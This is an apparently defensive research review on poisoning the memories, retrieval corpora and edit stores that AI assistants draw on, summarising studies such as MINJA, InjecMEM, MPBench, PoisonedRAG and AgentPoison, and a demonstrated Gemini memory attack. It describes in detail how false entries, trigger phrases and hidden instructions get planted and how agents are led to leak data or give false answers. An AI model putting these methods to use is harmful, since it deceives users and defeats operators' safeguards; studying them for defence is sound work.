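Larger models hold on to what they learned more often in some studies and less often in others. Across the 31 open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, larger models tended to rely more on memory, with a correlation of 0.53. But in the *MisleadQA* tests, false passages misled the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 64% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter one 85% of the time. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), which presents models with fabricated evidence for false claims, reports that a 72-billion-parameter model gave such claims slightly higher belief scores than a 32-billion-parameter one.

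The kind of false text may explain part of the disagreement. Fouilhé and colleagues mainly used one bare sentence, and many of their smallest models had never learned the true answer, so the sentence didn't contradict anything they knew. Larger models remember more facts, but they are also better at using a passage or a body of evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), all 31 models accepted the false answer more often.

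The newest models are still easy to mislead in at least one demanding test. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 items from pseudoscientific claims. In one, a user presents a personal theory of force, works through three examples that fit it and then asks for the actual force on a real object. The theory gives 24 newtons and standard physics gives 8. Among replies that matched either answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct one 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

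The worked examples misled the models more than the statement of the theory did. On the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of real answers by 30 percentage points, while removing the statement raised it by 8. The demonstrations that IKE adds to each edit might strengthen a false entry in the same way.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested questions that take a false claim for granted. Models were 2% to 11% more accurate with reasoning, but still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims when the question presupposed them strongly. *The Facade of Truth* instead found that reasoning models were more vulnerable to fabricated evidence, perhaps because they build on whatever premises they receive. Sun and colleagues likewise found that asking a model to explain its answer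 made it rely more on the context.

Two other studies give little reason to rely on reasoning as a defence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), misleading text often led GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to medium, to give false medical answers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant passage to economics exam questions reduced accuracy as much for models that reason by default as for other models. The second study is weaker evidence here because the passage was a distraction rather than a false fact.

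### Accepting corrections while refusing falsehoods

Useful corrections and false entries both contradict what the model learned. The retailer's model learned a 30-day window. If it relies on what it learned, it rejects the attacker's 90 days but also the genuine 14, and customers get an outdated answer. If it relies on the store instead, it accepts both entries. It learned nothing about the current window, so it can't tell which entry is genuine.

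Models can do better than this when their own knowledge is informative. In *ClashEval* (2024), Claude Opus and GPT-4o each took the context's answer about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong. When the context was wrong and the model was right, Claude Opus took the false answer 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. Models probably accept correct context more often than false context because they tend to be less sure of answers they get wrong.

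That doesn't help with facts that change after training. A model can be highly confident about who the prime minister is and still be out of date. Its confidence then makes it less likely to accept either a correct update or a false one.

Training a model to resist implausible claims has a similar drawback. Suppose a safety recall leads the retailer to accept returns of one kettle for a full year. An entry recording this would be true and important, but it would look less plausible than the attacker's 90 days, so the model would reject it and accept the attacker's entry.

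Training in the other direction, to make models follow examples in the prompt, is risky too. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, MetaICL and Symbol Tuning. MetaICL cut the share of real answers from 20.5% to 4.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, and Symbol Tuning cut it from 27.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3-8B.

The paper's method, J-ICL, trains the model to judge whether a rule in the prompt applies. It pairs examples where the rule applies to the question with examples where the wording marks the rule as private, hypothetical or not in use. This raised the share of real answers to 34.0% on Qwen3-8B and 43.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, and both models also got better at following valid examples.

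J-ICL suggests that a model can learn to resist some false context without ignoring all context. But the model learns to judge a rule by the wording around it, and an attacker controls that wording. A 90-day entry worded as current policy would give the model no cue to reject it. Also, in the training examples where the rule applied, the rule agreed with the established answer, whereas a real correction contradicts it. No published experiment seems to train a model to resist false context and then count how many true updates about the world it refuses.

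### Telling the model to check

Instructions have a large effect on whether a model accepts a false document. Jeripity Venkata asked the five models 100 of the film-style questions with a false document, under two different instructions. When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time. When the models were warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge instead, false answers fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek.

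GPT-5.2 did much worse under a similar instruction in tests by Sun and colleagues. The results aren't directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues used plausible passages and multiple-choice questions, while Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence and an explicit warning about errors.

An instruction to ignore the document would also block honest edits, although Jeripity Venkata did not test true corrections. It sends the model back to its own answer, which was wrong for 38% of GPT-5.5's original questions and 48% of Claude's. The retailer's assistant would go back to answering 30 days, and the edit store would be useless. Jeripity Venkata suggests, but did not test, a milder instruction to check claims from unverified sources against the model's own knowledge.

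Wang, Chu and colleagues tested an instruction to answer only from passages that apply to the question and to choose "insufficient information" if the passages conflict. When a true and a false passage appeared together, the models abstained 44% of the time, up from 2%. But the instruction also reduced correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3% when the prompt contained only a true passage. Each model had known only about 40% to 53% of these answers without a passage, so some of the lost answers were probably legitimate corrections.

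The instruction did little when the false passage appeared alone, which still misled the models 69% of the time. It helps only if the genuine entry also reaches the prompt. Even then, an attacker who plants a 90-day entry beside the 14-day one could stop the assistant from answering questions about returns nearly half the time, which may be enough for a rival who wants unhappy customers.

Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of each source and to ignore repetition. This weakened the effect of repeated text, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. For Gemma-3-4B, combining a credibility instruction with extra training reduced the effect by up to 79%. The training taught the model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, which doesn't require it to know which answer is true.

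Small models are especially poor at checking a passage against their own knowledge. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. About 60% repeated the passage's false answer, 36% gave some other wrong answer, and 4% were correct.

An instruction to treat entries as claims therefore needs to specify what the assistant should check them against. The assistant can't confirm the return window from memory, but it can check the retailer's published policy, provided the attacker can't change that too. The section "Who should be able to write, approve and use entries?" covers designs that limit which decisions the assistant can base on an unconfirmed entry.

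## How do malicious entries get into a store?

An attacker who doesn't control the prompt must first get the false sentence into the store. How hard this is depends mostly on who or what writes the entries. Nearly all the experiments on this step concern agent memories, which software fills automatically.

### Direct access

Someone with permission to write to the database can always add a malicious entry directly, so researchers have little reason to measure this step. AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG assume the planted text is already in place and study how it is retrieved, which the section "How does a poisoned entry come to be applied to a question?" covers.

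Direct access matters more for a company than for a private user. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, point out that an attacker who can edit the memory file on someone's own computer has already broken into that computer, and so gains little more by poisoning the memory. At the retailer, however, several people and programs may be able to change the edit store without controlling anything else.

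Permissions can also be wider than anyone intended. A security digest by zabuqasem reports that the default permissions in AgentCore, an Amazon service for running agents, let any agent read and change the memory of every other agent in the same account. If the retailer had used those defaults, an attacker who took over its stock-checking agent could have rewritten the memory of its customer-service assistant.

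### Ordinary use of a shared assistant

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant entries just by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that save each question with the reasoning that followed. For each new question, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar entries and gives them to the model as worked examples. One of the agents looks up hospital records, and the attacker wants it to fetch patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A.

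The attacker can't write the agent's reasoning, so they have to get the agent to produce it. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to patient B's file. The agent accepts this, looks up B and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again with part of the claim removed. The memory now contains an example of the switch, so the agent repeats it with less prompting. After four or five rounds of this, the claim is gone, and the memory holds a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. Because the question resembles what other users ask, the agent is likely to retrieve this record when answering them.

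MINJA works only if all users share one memory and the agent saves exchanges without checking their content. The medical agent and a general question-answering agent saved everything. A shopping agent saved only tasks that the user judged successful, but in this attack the user is the attacker.

In the table, "planted" is the percentage of attack questions that produced the malicious reasoning, and "worked" is the percentage of later users' questions that the agent then handled the same way.

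| Test | Model | Planted | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patient numbers | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Medical records, drug names | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| General questions | GPT-4 | 100 | 68.9 |
| General questions | GPT-4o | 100 | 68.9 |

On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a record, and the attack worked on 76.8% of later questions. But the memories were small, and the attacker sent most of the messages. Each test used 10 or 15 attack questions, and the attacker sent each one in five or six versions. That makes 60 to 90 messages, compared with 30 to 50 from everyone else.

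When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate with patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. With drug names it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and in the shopping test it hardly changed. They suggest questions about patients are short and alike, so harmless records crowd out the planted ones. Questions about a return window are also short and alike. A January 2026 study found that a well-filled store weakens such attacks (see "Can a poisoned edit be recognised from its text or from the model's answers?").

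MINJA mostly changes how an agent handles a request rather than which facts it states. In the test with general questions, the planted records made the agent shift its multiple-choice answer by four letters whenever a certain term appeared. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence about how often an assistant would repeat a false return window.

*InjecMEM* reduces the attack to one message, which the memory system logs like any other. Most of the message covers a broad topic, such as health, in general terms, so that the system files it under that topic and retrieves it for many later questions. The rest is a short string that makes the model give a fixed reply. The attacker can't predict where the string will appear in the final prompt, so they find it with an automated search that tests it at many positions in many sample prompts.

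MemoryOS, a memory system tested with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, retrieved the planted record for 61.4% of the first questions on the topic. Over the first 50 questions, the rate was 35.4%, because newer conversations competed with the record. Once the record was in the prompt, the model gave the attacker's reply 76.6% of the time. From start to finish, the attack worked 35.6% of the time on MemoryOS and 18.1% on MemGPT, another memory system.

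Finding the string requires full access to the model or a closely related one. A string found on the 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. A string found by searching on the 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions together worked 36.8% of the time on the 3-billion version and 64.2% on the 14-billion version. An attacker who doesn't know which model the retailer uses can also combine several strings, and a combination of three worked on the Qwen, Mistral and Llama models it targeted. The attack also requires the memory system to store messages in their original words, because a summary would probably destroy the string.

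Replacing the string with an ordinary written instruction never worked in these tests. A false fact in plain words might still work, because *InjecMEM* tries to force one fixed reply to every question on a topic, while the 90-day claim only has to look like the answer to a question about returns.

### Outside content that the assistant reads

Even if each customer has a separate memory, an attacker can reach it through something the customer asks the assistant to read. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, used this route to plant fake records of successful tasks in a data-analysis agent from the open framework MetaGPT. The agent keeps records of tasks that went well and imitates them in similar tasks.

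In Srivastava and He's attack, the attacker supplies a file that looks like ordinary documentation but contains code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory with 100 sensible records and 10 unsafe ones, such as advice to skip a data check and mark it as passed. The unsafe records carry labels such as "validated" and "safe". When the agent was then given 12 ordinary tasks, unsafe records made up 9% of its memory but 23 of the 48 records (48%) it retrieved as examples. The agent searched by both shared words and similar meaning, and a planted record had to rank highly in only one of these searches.

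Srivastava and He claim lasting changes in behaviour, but they measured only which records the agent retrieved, not whether it followed them. They wrote both the test tasks and the planted records, and the reported test involved only the 110 records from the attacker's file. The attack also needs an agent that runs code it finds in a document, and an attacker who can make an agent run code can often do more harm than changing its memory.

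Most outside content contains no code, but an agent can still save it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four write channels, one of which exists only in agents that write their own procedures.

| Channel | What starts the write | How an attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | Puts such an instruction in a web page or email |
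| Standing policy | The operator's general instruction to save useful information | States a falsehood that looks useful |
| Compaction | The conversation ends or gets too long, and the agent summarises it | Repeats a claim until it looks important enough for the summary |
| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a task and writes down the steps for reuse | Gets a harmful step into the task |

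The study lists nine weaknesses that expose these channels. Two are in the language models, which don't reliably separate instructions from data or track where each piece of text came from. Two are in the prompts, which contain vague rules about what to save and instructions to summarise text without regard to its source.

The other five are in the surrounding software. Text from every source shares one context, nothing checks an entry before it enters the memory, and an attacker can trigger compaction by supplying enough text. Agents that write their own procedures don't check them either, and when they refine a poisoned one, they keep the harmful step and build on it.

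The study's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases. It tests two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the malicious content into memory, and it averages 50.46% across the two agents. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those successful attacks in which the entry changes what the agent does in a later session, and it averages 41.05%.

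The two agents differed widely. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate followed by the RSR, both in percent.

| Attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remember | 18.25 / 44.23 | 42.67 / 86.33 |
| Instruction that waits for the user to say yes | 67.89 / 13.79 | 76.00 / 92.76 |
| Repeated claim | 45.10 / 11.31 | 85.17 / 69.86 |
| Plain false fact | 8.33 / 5.93 | 64.50 / 42.12 |
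| Fake record of a past success | 31.67 / 11.72 | 73.33 / 35.45 |
| Harmful step in a procedure | not applicable | 58.33 / 61.67 |

Multiplying the two numbers in a cell gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish, which averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The plain false fact, which most resembles the retailer's 90-day claim, worked about 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

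Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. The memory design an operator chooses can therefore matter more than the attacker's wording.

Other models might give different rates. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark also gave the hostile text directly to the agent, labeled as external and with an instruction not to trust it. An agent that finds the same text on its own may be less careful.

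### Public posts and editable sources

Anyone can post a comment on a social network, but an agent that reads the comment may not remember it. Seo and colleagues overcame this in an attack on personal agents that summarise trending posts for their user every day. The attacker writes comments that start on the thread's topic and then drift to an opinion about something else, such as a brand or a politician. To get the agent to remember them, the attacker also publishes a skill, an add-on that tells the agent how to summarise a feed.

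The comments carry a hidden mark in their choice of synonyms. The skill saves comments with this mark to memory, along with a note on which future decisions they are relevant to. When the user later asks about the brand or politician in the comments, the agent finds the saved opinions. Each part looks harmless on its own because the comments contain no instructions and the skill contains no opinions.

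With GPT-5.5, 91.0% of answers supported the attacker's side, compared with 41.8% when the memory was clean. Across six smaller or cheaper models, the average rose from 17.9% to 97.9%.

The attack depends on the user installing the attacker's skill. Seo and colleagues also tested the comments on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the hidden mark and the special format for saving them. Between 3% and 22% of answers then took the attacker's side, depending on the subject, and for three of the four subjects this share was lower than with a clean memory. The study therefore gives little reason to think that biased comments alone would change an agent's answers.

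Factual claims were harder to plant than opinions. Seo and colleagues planted records about 200 well-known conspiracy theories. When the records supported a theory, the agent agreed with the records only 28% of the time. Agreement rose to 63% after the researchers replaced the familiar names with invented ones to keep the model from using its prior knowledge.

A retrieval corpus built from a wiki or a public forum gives an attacker a simpler route, because the operator's software copies whole pages instead of choosing what to remember. The software has to copy the page before a moderator removes the false edit. After that, correcting the public page doesn't correct the corpus until the software copies the page again. If the retailer's assistant searched a customer forum, the attacker could post the 90-day claim there and wait for it to be copied. PoisonedRAG and similar experiments insert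 the false text directly into the corpus, so their success rates don't include the chance that a moderator catches the edit first.

### Why filters for prompt injection miss false facts

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Many systems filter for such instructions. Some poisoned entries contain them, but an entry that states a false fact doesn't need any.

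*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four of these filters on MPBench. The "strong signal" attacks contain an instruction or a suspiciously repeated claim, while the "weak signal" attacks read like ordinary facts, task records or procedures. The table gives the percentage of each type the filters caught and the percentage of harmless texts they flagged by mistake.

| Filter | Strong signal | Weak signal | Harmless text |
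|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| PromptArmor | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |

Training on memory attacks helped only a little. It raised PIGuard's overall detection rate from 38% to 48%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, caught slightly fewer attacks than the original.

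Even PromptArmor's 42.5% is probably too optimistic for the retailer, because the false 90-day entry contains nothing that would look suspicious to a reader who doesn't know the retailer's policy. Many of the benchmark's false facts serve purposes such as stealing passwords, which can make them easier to detect. One tells readers to re-enter their Wi-Fi credentials at an unfamiliar web address, and a careful reader could find that suspicious without knowing the company's policy.

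To isolate the effect of the instruction, Seo and colleagues ran 7,000 biased comments through a language-model filter, once with an added instruction to record the opinion and once without. The filter flagged all 7,000 comments with the instruction and 7 without it. A different filter, which checked the memory entries themselves for one-sided content, caught 82.1% and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. But because it looked for bias, it wasn't designed to catch false entries that are unbiased, such as a false return window.

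A filter can also be too specific. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the questions users sent during MINJA attacks. When the prompt described the exact trick, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack questions in one medical test but none in the shopping test. When the prompt asked it to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the 135 medical attack questions but also wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

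### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Most documented cases are demonstrations by security researchers. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a February 2025 post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains how he planted false memories in Google's Gemini. Gemini normally refuses to save memories while it processes an untrusted document. Rehberger's document avoided this by making Gemini end its summary with a question and an instruction to save certain "facts" if the user answered. When the user answered, Gemini treated the write as the user's own request and saved that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

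The attack works only if a user uploads the document, asks for a summary and answers the question. Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could spot the change and delete it. Google rated both the likelihood and impact as low. MPBench includes the same technique, which put more entries into OpenClaw's memory than any of the benchmark's other attacks. Rehberger had earlier planted a similar false age in ChatGPT, and Techzine reports that chatbot developers then restricted changes to long-term memory.

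Another demonstration used compaction. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concerns Amazon Bedrock Agents, which can keep a memory between sessions. According to a secondhand account by Live in the Future, the attacker gets the user to open a web page whose text influences the agent's summary of the session, so that a malicious instruction stays in the summary and enters the memory. In later sessions, the agent follows the instruction and secretly sends the user's conversation history to the attacker.

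Palo Alto Networks researchers Chen and Lu (2025) also presented an attack on Bedrock Agents that used a poisoned memory to steal data, in a conference talk titled *Breaking AI Agents*. Live in the Future adds that Unit 42 confirmed in March 2026 that attackers were using prompt injection through web content. This includes any instruction hidden in a web page, so it doesn't show that anyone has used the memory attack outside a test.

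Microsoft (2026) provides better evidence of real use. Its researchers found companies trying to plant memories in AI assistants to promote themselves. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

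These counts measure attempts and don't show how many memories changed. An attempt succeeds only if a visitor clicks, the assistant accepts a prompt from a link, and its memory feature acts on the instruction. Because the prompt arrives as if the visitor had typed it, a rule against saving text from outside documents may not stop it. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* notes that a saved entry can influence later conversations on other subjects.

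The companies wanted customers, and the retailer's rival could use the same kind of button to make shoppers' assistants prefer its shop. This would poison the assistants' memories, but not the retailer's edit store. There seems to be no public report of an attacker poisoning a store of curated edits.

### A store that only staff can change

No software fills the retailer's edit store automatically, so the success rates for writing to agent memories don't apply to it. MPBench's 50.46% measures how readily two agents save what they read. There seem to be no published experiments on how often staff would approve a false correction.

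Direct access carries over fully. Anyone who takes over a staff account, or a program with the same permissions, can change the 14-day entry.

MINJA and *InjecMEM* apply here only if customers' messages can become entries. This may be less obvious than in a shared memory. GRACE, for example, needs the right answer for each error it corrects. If the retailer takes these answers from customers who mark replies as wrong, an attacker can keep reporting the 14-day answer as a mistake and giving 90 days as the correction, even if only staff can write to the store.

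Attacks through outside content also apply when staff use an assistant to prepare corrections. Suppose the assistant reads supplier documents and drafts entries for a manager to approve. An instruction hidden in a PDF might get a false entry into the drafts, but a string like the one in *InjecMEM* would look strange to the manager. A plain false fact has a better chance of approval, because the PDF seems to support it. If the assistant can save entries without approval, its situation is much closer to that of Hermes and OpenClaw.

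MemoryGraft's fake records of successful tasks matter less here, because a store of factual corrections doesn't hold task records. But the attack would still be dangerous if an agent with write access to the store ran code from documents.

A false entry that gets past the staff may keep its influence longer than one in an agent's memory. The planted record in *InjecMEM* lost influence as new conversations arrived, and harmless questions displaced some of the records planted in *MINJA*. A curated store grows slowly, so it gains few entries that could displace a false one, and the retailer's may contain only one other entry about the return window.

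## How does a poisoned entry come to be applied to a question?

A false entry affects an answer only if the system selects it for the question and the model relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) treats these steps as two conditions for a successful attack on a retrieval corpus. The retrieval condition is that the system fetches the planted text for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when given that text. The same conditions apply to an edit store, except that a scope decision selects the entry instead of a search.

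### How a search ranks entries

Most retrieval systems rely on an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. If E(q) is the vector of the question and E(m) the vector of an entry, their cosine similarity is

cos(E(q), E(m)) = (E(q) · E(m)) / (|E(q)| × |E(m)|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In top-k retrieval, the system adds the k best-scoring entries to the prompt. For a memory M, Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, defines this in a form equivalent to

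Ret(M, q, k) = the k entries m in M with the highest cos(E(q), E(m))

Some systems, including the default one in *PoisonedRAG*, skip the division and rank by the numerator alone.

A plain top-k search selects entries only by how their scores rank. Suppose the retailer's assistant uses one, and for a question about returns the false 90-day entry scores 0.85, the genuine 14-day entry 0.82 and the best entry about delivery 0.41. If k is 5, all three reach the prompt, including the two that contradict each other. If k is 1, only the false entry does, because it scored 0.03 higher than the genuine one. The search also returns the k nearest entries even when none is relevant, such as when a customer asks about gift cards and the store has no entry on them.

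### Meeting both conditions at once

A planted text must rank high in the search and also lead the model to the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question ranks high but contains no answer, while a false statement may differ too much from the question to rank high. Zou and colleagues therefore placed the target question in front of a false passage of about 30 words. GPT-4 wrote the passage, and a model that read it alone had to give the false answer. In a second version, for an attacker with access to the retriever's parameters, an automated search adjusted the front part to raise the text's retrieval score.

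Zou and colleagues used 100 questions for each of three corpora, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and planted five texts per question. The attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the model that answered. When the attacker also had no access to the retriever, Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Before the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

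Their comparison with simpler attacks shows why both conditions matter. The table gives percentages for Natural Questions.

| What the attacker planted | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 | 3 |
| The false passage alone | 48 | 69 |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73 | 62 |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96 | 97 |

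The false passage worked quite well even without any text added in front of it. On HotpotQA, it took 99% of the places in the search results, and 100% of the answers were false. A typical entry in an edit store is one sentence about one fact, so it probably already resembles questions about that fact. An attacker who writes "The return window is now 90 days, not 30" may meet the retrieval condition without any extra work.

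The 97% is higher than such an entry would achieve, though. The attacker had planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so genuine texts made up only about 4% of those retrieved on Natural Questions. The model therefore rarely received anything that contradicted the false answer, whereas in the *MisleadQA* tests a single true passage greatly reduced false answers. In the main version of the attack, the planted text also began with the exact question the system would later receive, although Zou and colleagues report that rewording the questions was not a sufficient defence.

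Their scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any reply that contained the false answer. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies themselves, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The models are now several generations old, so the numbers are best treated as historical.

Later attacks need fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also plant a single document, and they criticise earlier attacks for needing several or working only on simple questions. A single planted text has to influence the answer more than the genuine texts in the same prompt, which is much closer to the retailer's situation. Defences that sample at random from the retrieved entries can work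 only in cases like this, where some of the entries are genuine (see "What do provenance checks establish, and what do they miss?").

### Entries that wait for a trigger

*PoisonedRAG* requires the attacker to choose the target questions in advance. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead targets any question that contains a particular short phrase, called a trigger. An automated search looked for a phrase that moves every question containing it into a part of the embedding space that ordinary questions don't occupy. The planted entries also contain the trigger, so they lie in the same region and questions with the trigger retrieve them. Other questions retrieve the usual entries. The search also favoured phrases that read naturally and led the agent to the attacker's chosen action.

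Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted 20 poisoned entries among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 among a hospital-records agent's 700 stored experiences. The hospital agent normally starts with only four experiences, but they enlarged its memory because almost every attack they tried worked when it was that small. This suggests that an edit store with a handful of entries would offer little built-in protection.

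On average, the agent retrieved only planted entries for 81.2% of the test questions. When it did, it chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The harmful outcome occurred in 62.6% of all tests. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 0.74 percentage points. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval figure is that high.

The end-to-end success rate of 62.6% needs caution. Fully poisoned retrievals explain success only about 48% of the time (81.2% of 59.4%), so the rest must have had another cause. In one test of a rival attack on the question-answering agent, the end-to-end score was 45.1%, even though just 1.2% of questions retrieved only planted entries and none of those produced the attacker's action. Retrievals that mixed planted and genuine entries may explain part of this, but the agent's ordinary mistakes may also have counted as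 successes, since it answered only 51% of questions correctly with no attack.

The attack also depends on someone putting the trigger in the question. When Gowda tested the retrieval step, it returned planted entries 25% of the time for ordinary questions and 100% of the time for questions containing the trigger. A trigger would suit the customer with the two-month-old kettle, who can type the phrase and get the 90-day answer while everyone else is still told 14 days. Staff who checked the assistant with normal questions would be unlikely to find anything wrong. A trigger would be much less useful to the rival, who wants every shopper to get the false answer and doesn't control what they type.

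### Scope decisions in edit stores

Mao and colleagues put false edits into WISE and MeLLo, but did not test a false edit against a genuine one for the same question. Any prediction about which one the system would apply is therefore inferred from its design rather than from an experiment.

SERAC passes only the best-matching entry to its second model. Suppose its classifier scores the 90-day entry at 0.90 and the 14-day entry at 0.86. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, but the second model receives only the 90-day entry, so the competing true entry offers no protection. The generation condition should also be easy to meet, because the second model is meant to answer in line with the edit it receives. An attacker could also plant entries in several wordings, so that one of them is the best match however a customer phrases the question.

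MeLLo has a similar weakness because it also supplies only the nearest entry, and it has no threshold. An attacker needs a sentence that is nearer than the genuine one and plainly contradicts the model's draft answer.

GRACE uses distance to determine whether a stored edit applies to a question. It finds the stored key nearest to the question's activation and applies that key's value only if that activation lies within the key's radius.

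Suppose a customer's question lies 0.8 from the genuine 14-day key and 0.3 from a poisoned 90-day key, and both keys have a radius of 1.0. The question lies within both radii, but the poisoned key is nearer, so GRACE uses its value and the customer hears 90 days. The genuine entry is intact and would have applied without the poisoned key.

The next table shows what happens to this question and two others when all keys share a different radius. The second question is also about returns, but its wording puts it 0.4 from the genuine key and 0.9 from the poisoned one. The third is about delivery times and lies 1.7 from the genuine key and 1.4 from the poisoned one.

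| Radius | First question, no poisoned key | First question, poisoned key added | Second question, poisoned key added | Delivery question, poisoned key added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | normal answer |
| 0.5 | 30 days | 90 days | 14 days | normal answer |
| 1.0 | 14 days | 90 days | 14 days | normal answer |
| 2.0 | 14 days | 90 days | 14 days | 90 days |

Once the poisoned key is present, no radius gives the right answer to the first question. Any radius wide enough to include the genuine key also includes the poisoned key, which is nearer to the question. A radius below 0.3 excludes the poisoned key, but it also excludes the genuine one, so the customer gets the outdated 30 days. With a very wide radius, the poisoned entry also applies to questions about delivery, which makes the attack easier to notice. The genuine entry has the same fault at that width,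 since it would answer the delivery question with 14 days if the poisoned key were absent.

An attacker who can write to the codebook directly could give the poisoned key a wider radius than the common one and leave the other keys alone. An attacker who submits a false correction through GRACE's normal editing routine has less freedom, because the routine shrinks the radii of neighbouring keys when their answers differ. GRACE also does poorly on rephrased questions, so the attacker might have to plant a separate key for each common wording.

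A poisoned key with a small radius can also block a correction without supplying an answer of its own. Suppose the poisoned key has a radius of 0.2 and the genuine key still has 1.0. The poisoned key is nearest to the first question, but the question lies outside its radius. Because GRACE checks only the nearest key, it doesn't try the genuine one, and the model gives the old 30-day answer.

Separate entries don't compete in WISE, because its corrections share one matrix, the side memory, and the router only selects between that and the original matrix. If someone trained both the 14-day and the 90-day correction into the side memory, the two would push the same weights in different directions, and WISE has no rule for which should prevail. An attacker might also target the router's threshold. Raising it would send more questions to the original matrix and so disable genuine corrections,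 while lowering it would send unrelated questions through the side memory.

MEMOIR keeps a more explicit record. For each edit, it stores a mask that marks which features the edited prompt activated most strongly, after a fixed reshuffling of their positions. When a new question arrives, MEMOIR computes its mask and finds the stored mask with the greatest overlap. If the overlap reaches a threshold, MEMOIR activates the columns that hold that edit. Otherwise, it switches the added matrix off. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues show that edited, rephrased and irrelevant prompts have clearly different overlaps, so one threshold can separate them. Because the stored masks determine which columns a question activates, someone who altered them could disconnect a question from its correction without changing any of the trained numbers.

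### Changing the search instead of the store

An attacker can make the same kind of change to a retrieval system by tampering with its embedding model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted weight editing to do this in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*. They changed a small number of the retriever's parameters so that chosen passages would outrank competing ones for chosen questions. They also adjusted the retriever to keep its results for other questions close to the original. The language model that writes the answer stays unchanged.

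They tested two widely used open retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3, with 100 target questions from each of the three collections that *PoisonedRAG* used. With the original retrievers, the top five results contained an average of 2.65 target passages on Natural Questions, 1.87 on MS-MARCO and 4.72 on HotpotQA. With the altered ones, the averages were 4.93, 4.84 and 5.00. Many of these passages were already in the top five before the attack, especially on HotpotQA. The figures count retrieved passages, not false answers, so they concern only the retrieval condition.

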